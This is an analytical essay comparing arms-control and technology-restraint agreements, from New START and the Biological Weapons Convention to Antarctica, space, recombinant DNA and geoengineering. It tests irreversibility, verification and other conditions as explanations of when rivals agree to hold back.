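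In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had still given no formal answer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits, but "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. By December, Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) described the offer as one Trump had turned down.

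Russia made a similar offer after Washington left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned a class of land-based missiles. As Cleobury describes, Moscow proposed that both sides keep observing the ban voluntarily, but Washington, which had left over alleged Russian cheating, refused. A government that believes its rival broke a binding treaty is unlikely to trust that rival's voluntary promise.

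The Russian promise on warheads is also hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, which the inspections had covered. Many missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, and both countries keep spares in storage. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators in February 2026 that Russia could pull ahead in a race to load these spares if the United States ignored the offer and began expanding its own force.

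The United States and Russia could not agree on a successor to New START because they wanted different treaties. The United States wanted one that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China replied that the United States and Russia have far more weapons and should reduce them first. By then Moscow and Washington no longer talked regularly, and the war in Ukraine made new talks politically harder.

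Nothing binding had replaced the treaty by December 2026. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. The three countries already discuss nuclear matters with Britain and France in a forum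 that dates from 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on disarmament, as Arms Control Today points out.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It has no inspection system. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

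The United States accepted a biological weapons ban without inspections partly because it had already decided to end its own program. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers considered them slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. American officials also doubted that inspections would work, since the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. They reasoned that a hidden violation would not matter much, much as Kennedy's advisers had about bombs in orbit.

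The reasoning held up better in space, where radar would have shown a large force being built, than in biology, where a weapons programme of any size could look from outside like a pharmaceutical industry. In about 1973 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which made medicines and also developed weapons. The whole Soviet programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Soviet leaders evidently rated these weapons more highly than Nixon's advisers did.

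In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this, but they had no right to visit the city and could not prove their case. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, followed him to the West in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

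Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of verification and to reliance on what states reported about themselves. This is probably right, although inspection would not have guaranteed detection. Iran had accepted IAEA inspectors, but it was an opposition group that revealed its secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, which led to sanctions. In the Soviet case, nobody could send inspectors to follow up the suspicions about Sverdlovsk, so governments argued over them for a decade.

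Mistrust may also have contributed to the violation. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind only in 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons work. The convention gave neither side a way to show that it was complying, so Soviet officials who wanted the programme could justify it as a response to an American one that did not exist.

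In one of the AI Safety Fundamentals readings, the military analyst Paul Scharre counts biological weapons among the complete bans that have fared better than detailed rules on how to use a weapon. He is writing mainly about use in war, which has been rare, and he thinks states hold back more because they fear retaliation in kind than because of treaties. That fear can discourage a state from using a weapon, but it also gives the state a reason to keep a secret stock, which the Biological Weapons Convention was meant to prevent.

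In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's biological sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. From 1995 a group of states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and might expose companies' trade secrets and American biodefence research.

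## Did rivals agree because the step could not be undone?

Some restraints held and others collapsed, possibly because the ones that held covered steps nobody could have undone. Rivals who disagree about whether a step would be good might still agree to postpone it, because they could take it later but could never reverse it. If this reasoning persuaded the negotiators, it might also persuade governments that disagree about other technologies with lasting effects.

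### The argument for keeping the choice open

Economists made the reasoning precise in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to value a project that would destroy something for good. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes their example, a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can either keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If they log it and later find that people valued the forest more than the timber, they cannot restore it, but if they keep it, they can still log it later. Arrow and Fisher therefore wanted the expected benefits of logging "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". The French economist Claude Henry published the same result in 1974.

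Fisher later wrote that this option value exists only when people are uncertain about the costs and benefits, expect to learn more with time, and have at least one irreversible alternative. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the matching rule for business, that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when delay would cost more than the firm expects to gain by waiting.

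The same arithmetic can lead opponents to agree. Suppose a new technology will turn out either good, worth +100 to everyone, or bad, worth −100, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released. Waiting one period lowers the payoff by 10 and reveals whether the technology is good or bad. An optimist puts the chance of the good outcome at 0.7 and a pessimist puts it at 0.3.

| Choice | Optimist (0.7) | Pessimist (0.3) |
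|---|---|---|
| Act now | 70 − 30 = 40 | 30 − 70 = −40 |
| Wait, then act only if the news is good | 70 − 10 = 60 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

Both do best by waiting, although one expects the technology to succeed and the other expects it to fail. If *p* is the chance of a good outcome, acting now is worth 200*p* − 100 and waiting is worth 100*p* − 10. The two are equal when *p* is 0.9, so only someone who put the chance above 0.9 would act at once. Someone who put it below 0.1 would refuse for good, because waiting would have a negative value. Anyone in between would prefer to wait.

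This result depends on the step being irreversible. If people could correct a bad outcome and limit their total loss to 10, the optimist and the pessimist would both act immediately, expecting gains of 67 and 23 respectively.

### When waiting stops paying

The example assumes that nobody else can act in the meantime. Suppose instead that a rival might move first, with probability *q*, and that the waiting side then loses *L*. The optimist's expected gain from waiting falls to 60 − *qL*, so acting becomes better once *qL* exceeds 20. If *L* is 100, that happens when the chance of a rival moving first is more than one in five.

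If the pessimist is sure that the optimist would otherwise move first, it values waiting at 20 − 100 = −80 and acting at −40. A government that thinks a technology will probably do harm could therefore rush to release it, provided that going first avoids the loss of 100.

Both sides must also expect to learn something useful by waiting. If one period brings no new information, the optimist would get only 30 by acting after the delay, and so prefers to act now for 40. The pessimist would never act. In this example, a test must give the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time before either side will give up 10 for it. A test that is right 65 per cent of the time would not change either side's decision. After a bad result the optimist would still put the chance of success at about 56 per cent, and after a good result the pessimist would put it at about 44 per cent. They would still disagree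 about what to do, even though they had the same evidence and agreed about how reliable it was.

Critics of solar geoengineering argue that small outdoor trials cannot show what it would do to the climate. If they are right, there is little point in waiting for better science, and the choice is between using the technology without that knowledge and not using it.

The economic result is less general than it may seem. Arrow, Fisher and Henry dealt mainly with yes-or-no decisions, while many real decisions are about how much to do. Some later economists concluded that the argument for delay often fails for decisions of this second kind. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the argument and find that it fails only in two cases, which they consider special and probably unimportant in practice. But they define flexibility as the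 room a choice leaves for later ones, and in some problems the largest first investment leaves the most room. Keeping options open can then mean doing more now, which is how supporters of geoengineering research see their case.

### What the negotiators said

If rivals agreed because a step was irreversible, that should appear among the reasons they gave. Those reasons are imperfect evidence, because diplomats write preambles to please everyone who has to sign, and people do not always mention what they take for granted. Private records are better evidence, but they are much fuller for Antarctica and space than for the other cases.

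| Agreement | Reasons in the text | Interest and cost | Lasting harm as a stated concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Peace and scientific cooperation | Keeping rival forces out; no bases to dismantle | Fallout, and damage to the ice cap |
| Outer Space Treaty | Common interest in peaceful exploration | Protecting spy satellites; poor military value of orbital bombs | An arms race that no one could reverse |
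| Recombinant DNA pause | Possible spread of hazardous DNA | Short delay | Implied by the fear of spread |
| Heritable editing | Human dignity, safety, public agreement | Protecting other gene therapies from scandal | Listed among several concerns |
| CBD geoengineering decision | Precaution, inadequate science, risks to nature and society | No programmes to give up | Not stated |

In the preamble to the Antarctic Treaty, the twelve governments appealed to peace, the freedom of science and the United Nations Charter. The word "forever" there refers to how long they wanted Antarctica to be used peacefully, not to lasting damage. The fear of permanent harm came up in private. According to *Cold Calculations*, Secretary of State Dulles told the British foreign secretary in Manila in the spring of 1958 that thermonuclear explosions might melt the Antarctic ice and raise sea levels by twenty to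 thirty feet. He had a similar fear about nuclear explosions in space.

Dulles died in May 1959, and his worry did not become the American position. Officials had already dismissed India's environmental warnings as unsupported by any known scientific evidence. At the conference, Herman Phleger used a version of the option-value argument against the ban, contending that it would close off a choice too early. Because nuclear research might develop in unforeseen ways, he said, the delegates were "in no position to place arbitrary restrictions on such activities".

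The southern governments feared fallout, which is a different motive from wanting to keep a choice open. Fallout cannot be undone, but these governments mainly objected that other countries' explosions would harm their populations. Argentina said that its proposal reflected "the global inequality with respect to nuclear tests". Strategic interest mattered more to the United States. Musto writes that Washington led the negotiations partly because it feared the Soviet Union might soon put nuclear weapons on the continent. Americas Quarterly explains the final American concession on similar grounds.

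Article IV of the treaty, which left every government's position on sovereignty as it was, better supports the hypothesis. But the governments had set the dispute aside rather than waited to learn more, since nobody expected new evidence to show who owned Antarctica.

In 1960 President Eisenhower warned the United Nations of a "point of no return" in space. This was the plainest appeal to irreversibility in any of the five cases, but it produced no agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963, when the danger of an irreversible arms race was much the same but both had dropped the conditions that blocked the earlier proposals.

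The recombinant DNA pause fits the economic argument best. Berg's committee warned in its letter that new DNA might spread through human, animal, plant or bacterial populations "with unpredictable effects", and it expected to know more within months. Its case met all three of Fisher's conditions, though it did not discuss irreversibility by name. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff did discuss it in *Science* in June 1976, more than a year after the pause had ended. He wrote that people could stop splitting the atom or visiting the moon, but could not recall a new form of life. The most explicit version of the argument therefore came from an opponent of the compromise guidelines that were about to govern the research.

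The organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing listed six concerns, one of which was that an altered gene would be hard to remove from the human population and would cross borders. The other five included the accuracy of the technique, social inequality and the ethics of altering human evolution. The summit tied its call for restraint to safety and public agreement. European governments had based the Oviedo Convention on human dignity. Making edits reversible would therefore address only some of the objections to editing.

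The parties to the biodiversity convention restrained geoengineering in response to commercial plans and scientific uncertainty, and did not sort techniques by how hard each would be to undo. They first restrained ocean fertilisation, which operators can end without a jump in temperature. In 2010 they put it under the same rule as spraying particles into the stratosphere, the technique that is most dangerous to stop.

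Irreversibility was therefore never the main stated reason for agreement, though it was a supporting reason in some cases. The failures also suggest that it was not enough to make rivals agree. The Baruch Plan failed even though few steps have been harder to undo than the invention of the atomic bomb.

### Precaution, and the cost of doing nothing

The precautionary principle gives irreversible harm a formal place in environmental diplomacy. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the Earth Summit in 1992. Under it, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

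The Rio wording rules out one excuse for inaction but does not tell governments which measures to take. It applies to serious damage even when the damage is reversible, and it covers only cost-effective measures. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) treats it as one of the weak and sensible versions of the precautionary principle. Stronger versions, which Sunstein (2003) sums up as "better safe than sorry", call for caution until someone has established that an activity is safe.

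The Rio Declaration came too late to influence the Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty or the recombinant DNA pause. It did shape the geoengineering decisions, which ask governments to act "in accordance with the precautionary approach". Both opponents and supporters of geoengineering can appeal to it. Opponents see geoengineering as the threat and a moratorium as the precaution. Supporters can answer that warming is the irreversible threat, and that uncertainty about a cooling method should not delay work on that method.

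Sunstein's main objection to a rule against irreversible harm is that every option may bring permanent losses, so that people face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Using less fossil fuel, for example, may mean using more nuclear power, which has lasting risks. Antarctica was another example. While Dulles feared that bombs would melt the ice, an American engineer named Hugh Auchincloss Brown was writing to governments to recommend melting it with bombs. He believed that the growing weight of the ice would tip the earth off its axis and cause a global flood.

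Brown's theory was wrong, but the objection also holds in ordinary cases. Suppose a new therapy would save 1,000 lives a year, and regulators hold it back for two years because it might have a permanent harmful effect. If it turns out to be safe, 2,000 people will have died because of the delay, which is also irreversible. In the earlier example, such deaths count toward the loss from waiting. Once that loss exceeds 30, the optimist prefers to act now and the pessimist prefers never to act, so they no longer agree to wait.

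Deaths caused by a pause accumulate over time, but regulators can end the pause when they learn that it is doing more harm than good. They cannot do the same for a harmful organism or gene that has spread beyond control. This is a good reason to accept some harm from delay, though not unlimited harm, and it holds only if people will actually end the pause. A long halt can disperse scientists and deter funders, as seems to have happened with iron fertilisation, which makes the delay hard to reverse too.

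The 1974 pause did little harm because it lasted only about seven months, and people with diabetes, who would be among the first to benefit from the new technique, could already get insulin from pigs and cattle. Delaying heritable editing also does little harm to most couples, because embryo testing already serves them, but it does more harm to the few whom testing cannot help.

Sunstein separates the economist's concern about losing flexibility from the belief that certain things are unique and that nothing could make up for losing them. Someone who sees an extinct species in the second way would not accept a sum of money as its equivalent. The belief that deliberately altering human heredity violates human dignity is a similar kind of claim. No safety trial would answer it, so a person who holds it has no reason to treat a pause as a period of waiting, though an economist might support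 the same pause as a chance to learn more.

### Agreeing on the rule but not the reason

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls an arrangement of this sort an incompletely theorised agreement. People agree on a particular result and a narrow reason for it without discussing their deeper principles. In his example, supporters of protecting endangered species can all vote for the same law, though some believe that people owe duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

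This explains more of the cases than option value does, because it doesn't require the parties to make the same calculation or even to want to keep the choice open. It closely fits the restraint on heritable editing, where scientists worried about safety, Catholics who reject IVF and disability campaigners all oppose pregnancies from edited embryos today. The biologists at Asilomar reached a narrower agreement, on how to contain *E. coli*, and the organisers kept eugenics and biological weapons off the programme.

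Sunstein also describes the reverse situation, in which people share a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion, so someone else must decide the hard cases. The geoengineering decision is another example. Governments accepted its wording in 2010 but still dispute whether a balloon carrying a little mineral dust is a small study in a controlled setting. Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who can settle such a dispute by deciding a case. The biodiversity convention has no equivalent body for its geoengineering paragraph.

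The philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a modus vivendi and an overlapping consensus is more useful for the two Cold War treaties. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he takes a treaty between two states with conflicting aims as the typical modus vivendi. Each side keeps the treaty because it would not benefit from breaking it, once the damage to its reputation is counted. Each would still pursue its own goals at the other's expense if conditions changed. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions or philosophies support the same principles for their own moral reasons, and continue to do so if their side becomes dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century had only a modus vivendi, because either faith would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough to suppress the other.

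Rawls was describing citizens of a democracy, and governments may never form the kind of consensus he wanted. But his test of whether support survives a shift in power still applies to treaties. The ban on bombs in orbit began as a modus vivendi, since the United States promised restraint only as long as the Soviet Union refrained. Satellites have since become far more valuable targets. If Russia is developing a weapon to destroy them from orbit, as the United States alleges, its support for the ban probably depended on the old conditions.

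The Antarctic Treaty has survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and the rise of China, but that may not show a stronger commitment. No party has yet had much to gain by putting weapons in Antarctica, so the treaty has not faced the same test. The later mining ban comes closer to an overlapping consensus, because Australia and France abandoned a convention that would have allowed regulated mining and argued for protecting the continent instead. It will be clearer whether the other parties share that commitment if Antarctic minerals ever become worth extracting.

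## What made agreement possible in some cases and not in others?

Irreversibility alone did not bring rivals to agreement, and most scholars of restraint, who have concentrated on weapons, have looked for the cause elsewhere. The political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Most arms competition has gone on without agreed limits, so a theory has to explain the exceptions.

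### Military value and practicality

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) explain the success of arms control by its desirability and feasibility. States judge desirability by weighing a weapon's military value against its horror, including cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting a stable balance. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear limit, obey it in practice, check each other's compliance and bring in every state that matters.

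Whether rivals can agree to give up a weapon depends most on its military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but most states have renounced gas, while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs because no other weapon can replace them. Gas is still useful in war, since it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their sight and breathing, but states have given it up because they find it horrible and expect the enemy to use it in return.

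States may want a limit but find it impractical to follow, as happened with submarines. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but found that this exposed its submarines to attack by even lightly armed merchant ships. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has worked better, partly because armies may still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily.

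Scharre and Lamberth find that legal status makes almost no difference to compliance and that fear of retaliation matters more. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other.

They argue that bans on taking weapons into new places have succeeded only where the line was clear and weapons there had little military value. This fits Antarctica and space well, but it fits the other three cases less well, because a laboratory that broke the 1974 pause would have feared its colleagues' disapproval rather than retaliation.

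### How much can inspectors see?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals continue arms races, even though stopping would save both sides money, because the inspections needed to enforce an agreement may reveal too much. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the failure to agree, since a state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the inspecting state could use the information to win a war or an arms race.

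In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. Without inspectors, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret arming costs *k* and has a chance λ of producing the weapon, and *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. The left side is the expected penalty. *S* is what the two states save by having a deal, and so the most that the cheater can lose. The other state discovers the cheating if the weapon appears, or if its satellites and spies detect a failed attempt, which they do with probability τ. The factor δ, a little below 1, makes the next round count for less than the current one.

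If *k* is 0.1, λ is 0.2, *G* is 5, *S* is 2 and δ is 0.9, the temptation is 0.8, and the penalty matches it when τ is about 0.31. The two states can manage without inspectors if satellites would catch half of all failed attempts, but they need inspectors if satellites would catch only a tenth. In that case the deal works only if the inspectors' other discoveries do little harm.

Negotiations between the world wars succeeded in limiting large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Large warships took years to build in open yards, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, which Britain refused because they would have revealed how little war material it had. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

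In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the office that concealed weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors investigating the concealment could have learned how to defeat that security, at a time when the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections of the office and of the presidential palaces, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

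In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections that limited what each side could learn about the other's weapons. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Under the more limited system, a sensor at a missile factory would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

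Antarctica was easy to inspect because the superpowers kept few secrets there. In space and under the 1963 test ban, each side could monitor the other from outside its territory. Ease of verification explains less about the three scientific and environmental cases, where nobody set up inspections. This explanation also assumes that governments would accept a deal if they could check it. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it.

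### Telling military from civilian use

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this does not rule out arms control, because technologies differ in two ways. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which affects how much monitoring a deal needs. The second is how widely the technology is used across the economy and the armed forces, which affects how much inspectors would learn by accident. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies by these two traits.

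| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian use | Few obstacles to a deal: long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Deals with limited monitoring: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell military from civilian use | Deals on narrow subjects or with intrusive inspection: nuclear material | "Dead zone", where talks usually fail: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

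The Outer Space Treaty was easier to negotiate in 1967 than a similar treaty would have been ten years later, because satellites' uses multiplied and became harder to tell apart. American analysts of the 1960s could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and companies were coming to depend on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of superpower talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 failed. In the first, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which Washington considered a civilian vehicle.

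Only two technologies fell into the easiest category, so the evidence for it is thin. Vaynman and Volpe also don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

### What has a precedent?

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) classifies agreements by who enforces them (professions, states or international bodies) and by whether they restrict a technology's development, spread or use. It finds that only one kind of multilateral arrangement has a strong record for powerful military technologies, in which a few states keep the technology, agree on norms for using it and stop others from acquiring it. Its model for this arrangement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

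There seems to be no clear case in which major powers stopped developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States and Britain could give up germ weapons because they had nuclear ones. The Outer Space Treaty restricted where states could put weapons but let them keep developing them. The 1963 test ban also fits the pattern, since the superpowers could keep testing underground.

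Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that, in agreements among scientists, colleagues' disapproval restrains researchers only while the rewards for breaking the agreement, in money or national power, stay modest. They are less convincing when they count gene-edited babies among the failures of the Asilomar conference, because its organisers had deliberately left human genetic engineering off the programme.

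### Eight conditions

These theories and the cases suggest eight conditions that might help rivals agree:

1. Little present value given up. The parties lose little by holding back, because the step is not yet useful or because something else does the same job.
2. Action before deployment. No party has yet come to rely on the technology. Lamberth and Scharre think this makes a ban easier, since no armed force has to surrender something it needs.
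3. A loss both sides fear. Each party expects to suffer if the restraint fails.
4. A clear line. The parties can nearly always tell whether an action breaks the agreement.
5. Verification that exposes no secrets. Each party can check on the others without learning things that would endanger them.
6. Few decisive parties. A handful of states or laboratories could prevent the step by agreeing among themselves.
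7. The underlying dispute left open. No party has to concede the larger quarrel, such as who owns a territory or whether an embryo has rights.
8. A way to review or leave. The parties know how they can reconsider the agreement or withdraw from it.

The table scores the five cases and the six failures. For attempts that never produced a treaty, the scores refer to the main proposals.

| Case | Little value lost | Early action | Shared loss | Clear line | Safe checks | Few parties | Dispute left open | Review or exit |
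|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Present | Present | Partly | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Outer Space Treaty | Present | Present | Present | Partly | Partly | Present | Present | Present |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Partly | Partly | Present | Present | Partly | Partly | Present | Present |
| Restraints on heritable editing | Present | Present | Partly | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Partly |
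| Geoengineering decision | Present | Present | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Present | Partly |
| *Failures* | | | | | | | | |
| Baruch Plan | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Partly |
| Moon Agreement | Partly | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| Cloning treaty | Partly | Present | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
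| Test halt, 1958–61 | Partly | Absent | Present | Present | Partly | Partly | Present | Present |
| New START | Partly | Absent | Present | Present | Partly | Partly | Partly | Present |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Partly | Partly | Partly | Present | Absent | Partly | Present | Present |

The scores of "partly" are the doubtful ones, for these reasons:

| Case | Reasons for the doubtful scores |
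|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Shared loss: American fears are on record, but Soviet ones are mostly Western guesses |
| Outer Space Treaty | Clear line: the Soviet partial-orbit missile slipped through the wording. Safe checks: radar could track an object but not see inside it |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Value: some laboratories had to stop work. Early action: the technique was already in use, but the most worrying experiments were mostly still plans. Safe checks: colleagues knew one another's plans, but nobody inspected. Few parties: the field was small but spread over many countries |
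| Restraints on heritable editing | Shared loss: a scandal would hurt other gene therapists, while some companies see a business. Review: governments can repeal their own laws, but have no joint procedure |
| Geoengineering decision | Shared loss: some fear the technology, others fear being without it. Safe checks: a large programme would be hard to hide, a small trial easy to miss. Review: the parties can revisit the text, but no body judges whether its conditions are met |
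| Baruch Plan | Exit: the United States could have stopped between stages, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back what it had disclosed |
| Moon Agreement | Value: mining was far off, but some expected it to pay |
| Cloning treaty | Value: Britain wanted research cloning. Shared loss: nearly all objected to cloned babies, but no state feared another's cloning. Clear line: cloning for research and for birth begin the same way |
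| Test halt | Value: low just after each side had finished a series of tests, much higher by 1961. Safe checks: small underground tests could escape notice. Few parties: France had promised nothing |
| New START | Value: each side kept a large force but could not enlarge it. Safe checks: inspections stopped in 2020. Few parties: Washington later wanted China included. Dispute: shorter-range weapons, set aside in 2010, blocked a successor |
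| Biological Weapons Convention | Value: Washington thought germ weapons nearly useless, Moscow did not. Early action: the United States had a programme until 1969. Shared loss: germs could harm the attacker's own side, which did not deter Moscow. Few parties: the superpowers mattered most, but many states could make such weapons |

### Which conditions separate success from failure

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is how much of value the rivals gave up. They gave up little in four of the five successes and in none of the six failures. The test halt also shows that the value of a forbidden step can change within a few years.

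The only condition common to all five successes is that they left the underlying dispute open. This seems to help rivals reach an agreement more than it helps them keep it. The Baruch Plan, the Moon Agreement and the cloning treaty would each have settled the dispute in someone's favour, and the states that mattered most did not accept them. The test halt and the Biological Weapons Convention left the larger rivalry alone, and both took effect before they broke down.

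Many of the successful agreements were also made early, but so were the Moon Agreement and the cloning treaty, which failed. States may still expect to profit from a step they have not yet taken. Acting early may matter more for keeping agreements than for reaching them, since the three that took effect and then failed (the test halt, New START and the Biological Weapons Convention) all concerned weapons that at least one party had already developed.

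A shared loss, a clear line, few decisive parties and a way to review or leave appear about as often in failures as in successes. The result for clear lines is surprising because Scharre and Lamberth consider clarity essential, but their evidence comes mostly from wartime, when soldiers have to apply a rule under fire. In peacetime a vague text may be easier to agree on, as the geoengineering decision was, and the parties can argue about its meaning afterwards.

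The small number of parties probably matters more for weapons than for the scientific cases, because if one nuclear power leaves an agreement, the others may have to follow. The scientist who broke the norm against heritable genome editing in 2018 did lasting harm to a few people, but other laboratories had no need to copy him.

An agreement can also be too easy to leave. Almost nothing bound the parties to the test halt, while the Antarctic Treaty's slow withdrawal procedure gives the other parties time to respond.

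Safe verification was fully present in only one success and one failure, but it matters a great deal when a party wants what it has promised to give up. The Soviet Union seems to have kept the ban on bombs in orbit, which were of little use to it, but it secretly broke the ban on germ weapons, which it valued. Neither ban was backed by inspections. Coe and Vaynman's inequality gives the same result, because little monitoring is needed to offset a small temptation to cheat.

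### Could something else explain the pattern?

The simplest alternative explanation is that great powers sign only agreements that suit them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research group, ridicules the idea that hostile states will "limit the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". It draws on the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book was subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. The table partly supports this view, since the condition that best predicts success is that the parties give up little of value.

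The INF Treaty is evidence against the view that rivals can only give up weapons they have not yet deployed, because the superpowers agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles already in service. Both had other missiles to fall back on, however, so the treaty does not contradict the finding that agreement is easier when substitutes exist.

Superpower interest also explains too little about when agreements were reached, since orbital bombs were poor weapons years before the two sides agreed to ban them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued more than one at once. In 1963 the United States wanted both a calmer rivalry in space and safety for its spy satellites.

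Vaynman explains the timing differently. When an adversary's domestic politics become unsettled, its rival grows less sure that the adversary will cheat, and a closely monitored deal becomes worth the risk. In her example, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers studied President Ronald Reagan's political troubles in late 1986, a year before the INF Treaty. Her account fits Antarctica less well, because neither superpower had just changed its government in 1959. Warmer relations helped then, but they are not required either. According to an article in War on the Rocks, arms control is possible in tense periods as well as better ones. The superpowers took up the ban on orbital bombs in earnest in the same month as the Cuban missile crisis.

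Smaller states have had most influence where a consensus rule gave them a veto, as with nuclear explosions and mining in Antarctica. In both cases they changed an agreement that the great powers already wanted. Smaller states could not get the great powers to join agreements the latter did not want, such as the Moon Agreement.

Without scientists' networks, the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments could not have been organised so quickly. These networks also helped in Antarctica, where the International Geophysical Year had shown that rival expeditions could work side by side. But scientists seem able only to tell governments how to carry out an agreement, not to make them want one. The experts' agreement in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests did not save the test halt, and the consultants' report behind the Baruch Plan did not bring about international control of atomic energy.

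Public anger over fallout helped bring about the 1963 test ban but did not end the arms race. Opposition to cloning babies was almost universal, yet it did not produce a treaty. The law professor Rebecca Crootof counts public opinion among the influences on weapons bans but calls it "far from decisive".

These explanations overlap with the eight conditions. A superpower has an interest in an agreement partly because it would give up little, and scientists can organise a pause partly because few laboratories are involved. The explanations help account for who pushed for an agreement, but the conditions are still needed to explain why it succeeded.

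### What eleven cases cannot prove

The table contains only eleven of the 6,561 possible combinations of scores, since each of the eight conditions can take three scores. In all five successes, the score for giving up little value is the same as the score for acting early, so those cases cannot show which mattered. Only the Moon Agreement and the cloning treaty suggest that value mattered more, because states acted early in both but some expected to lose something.

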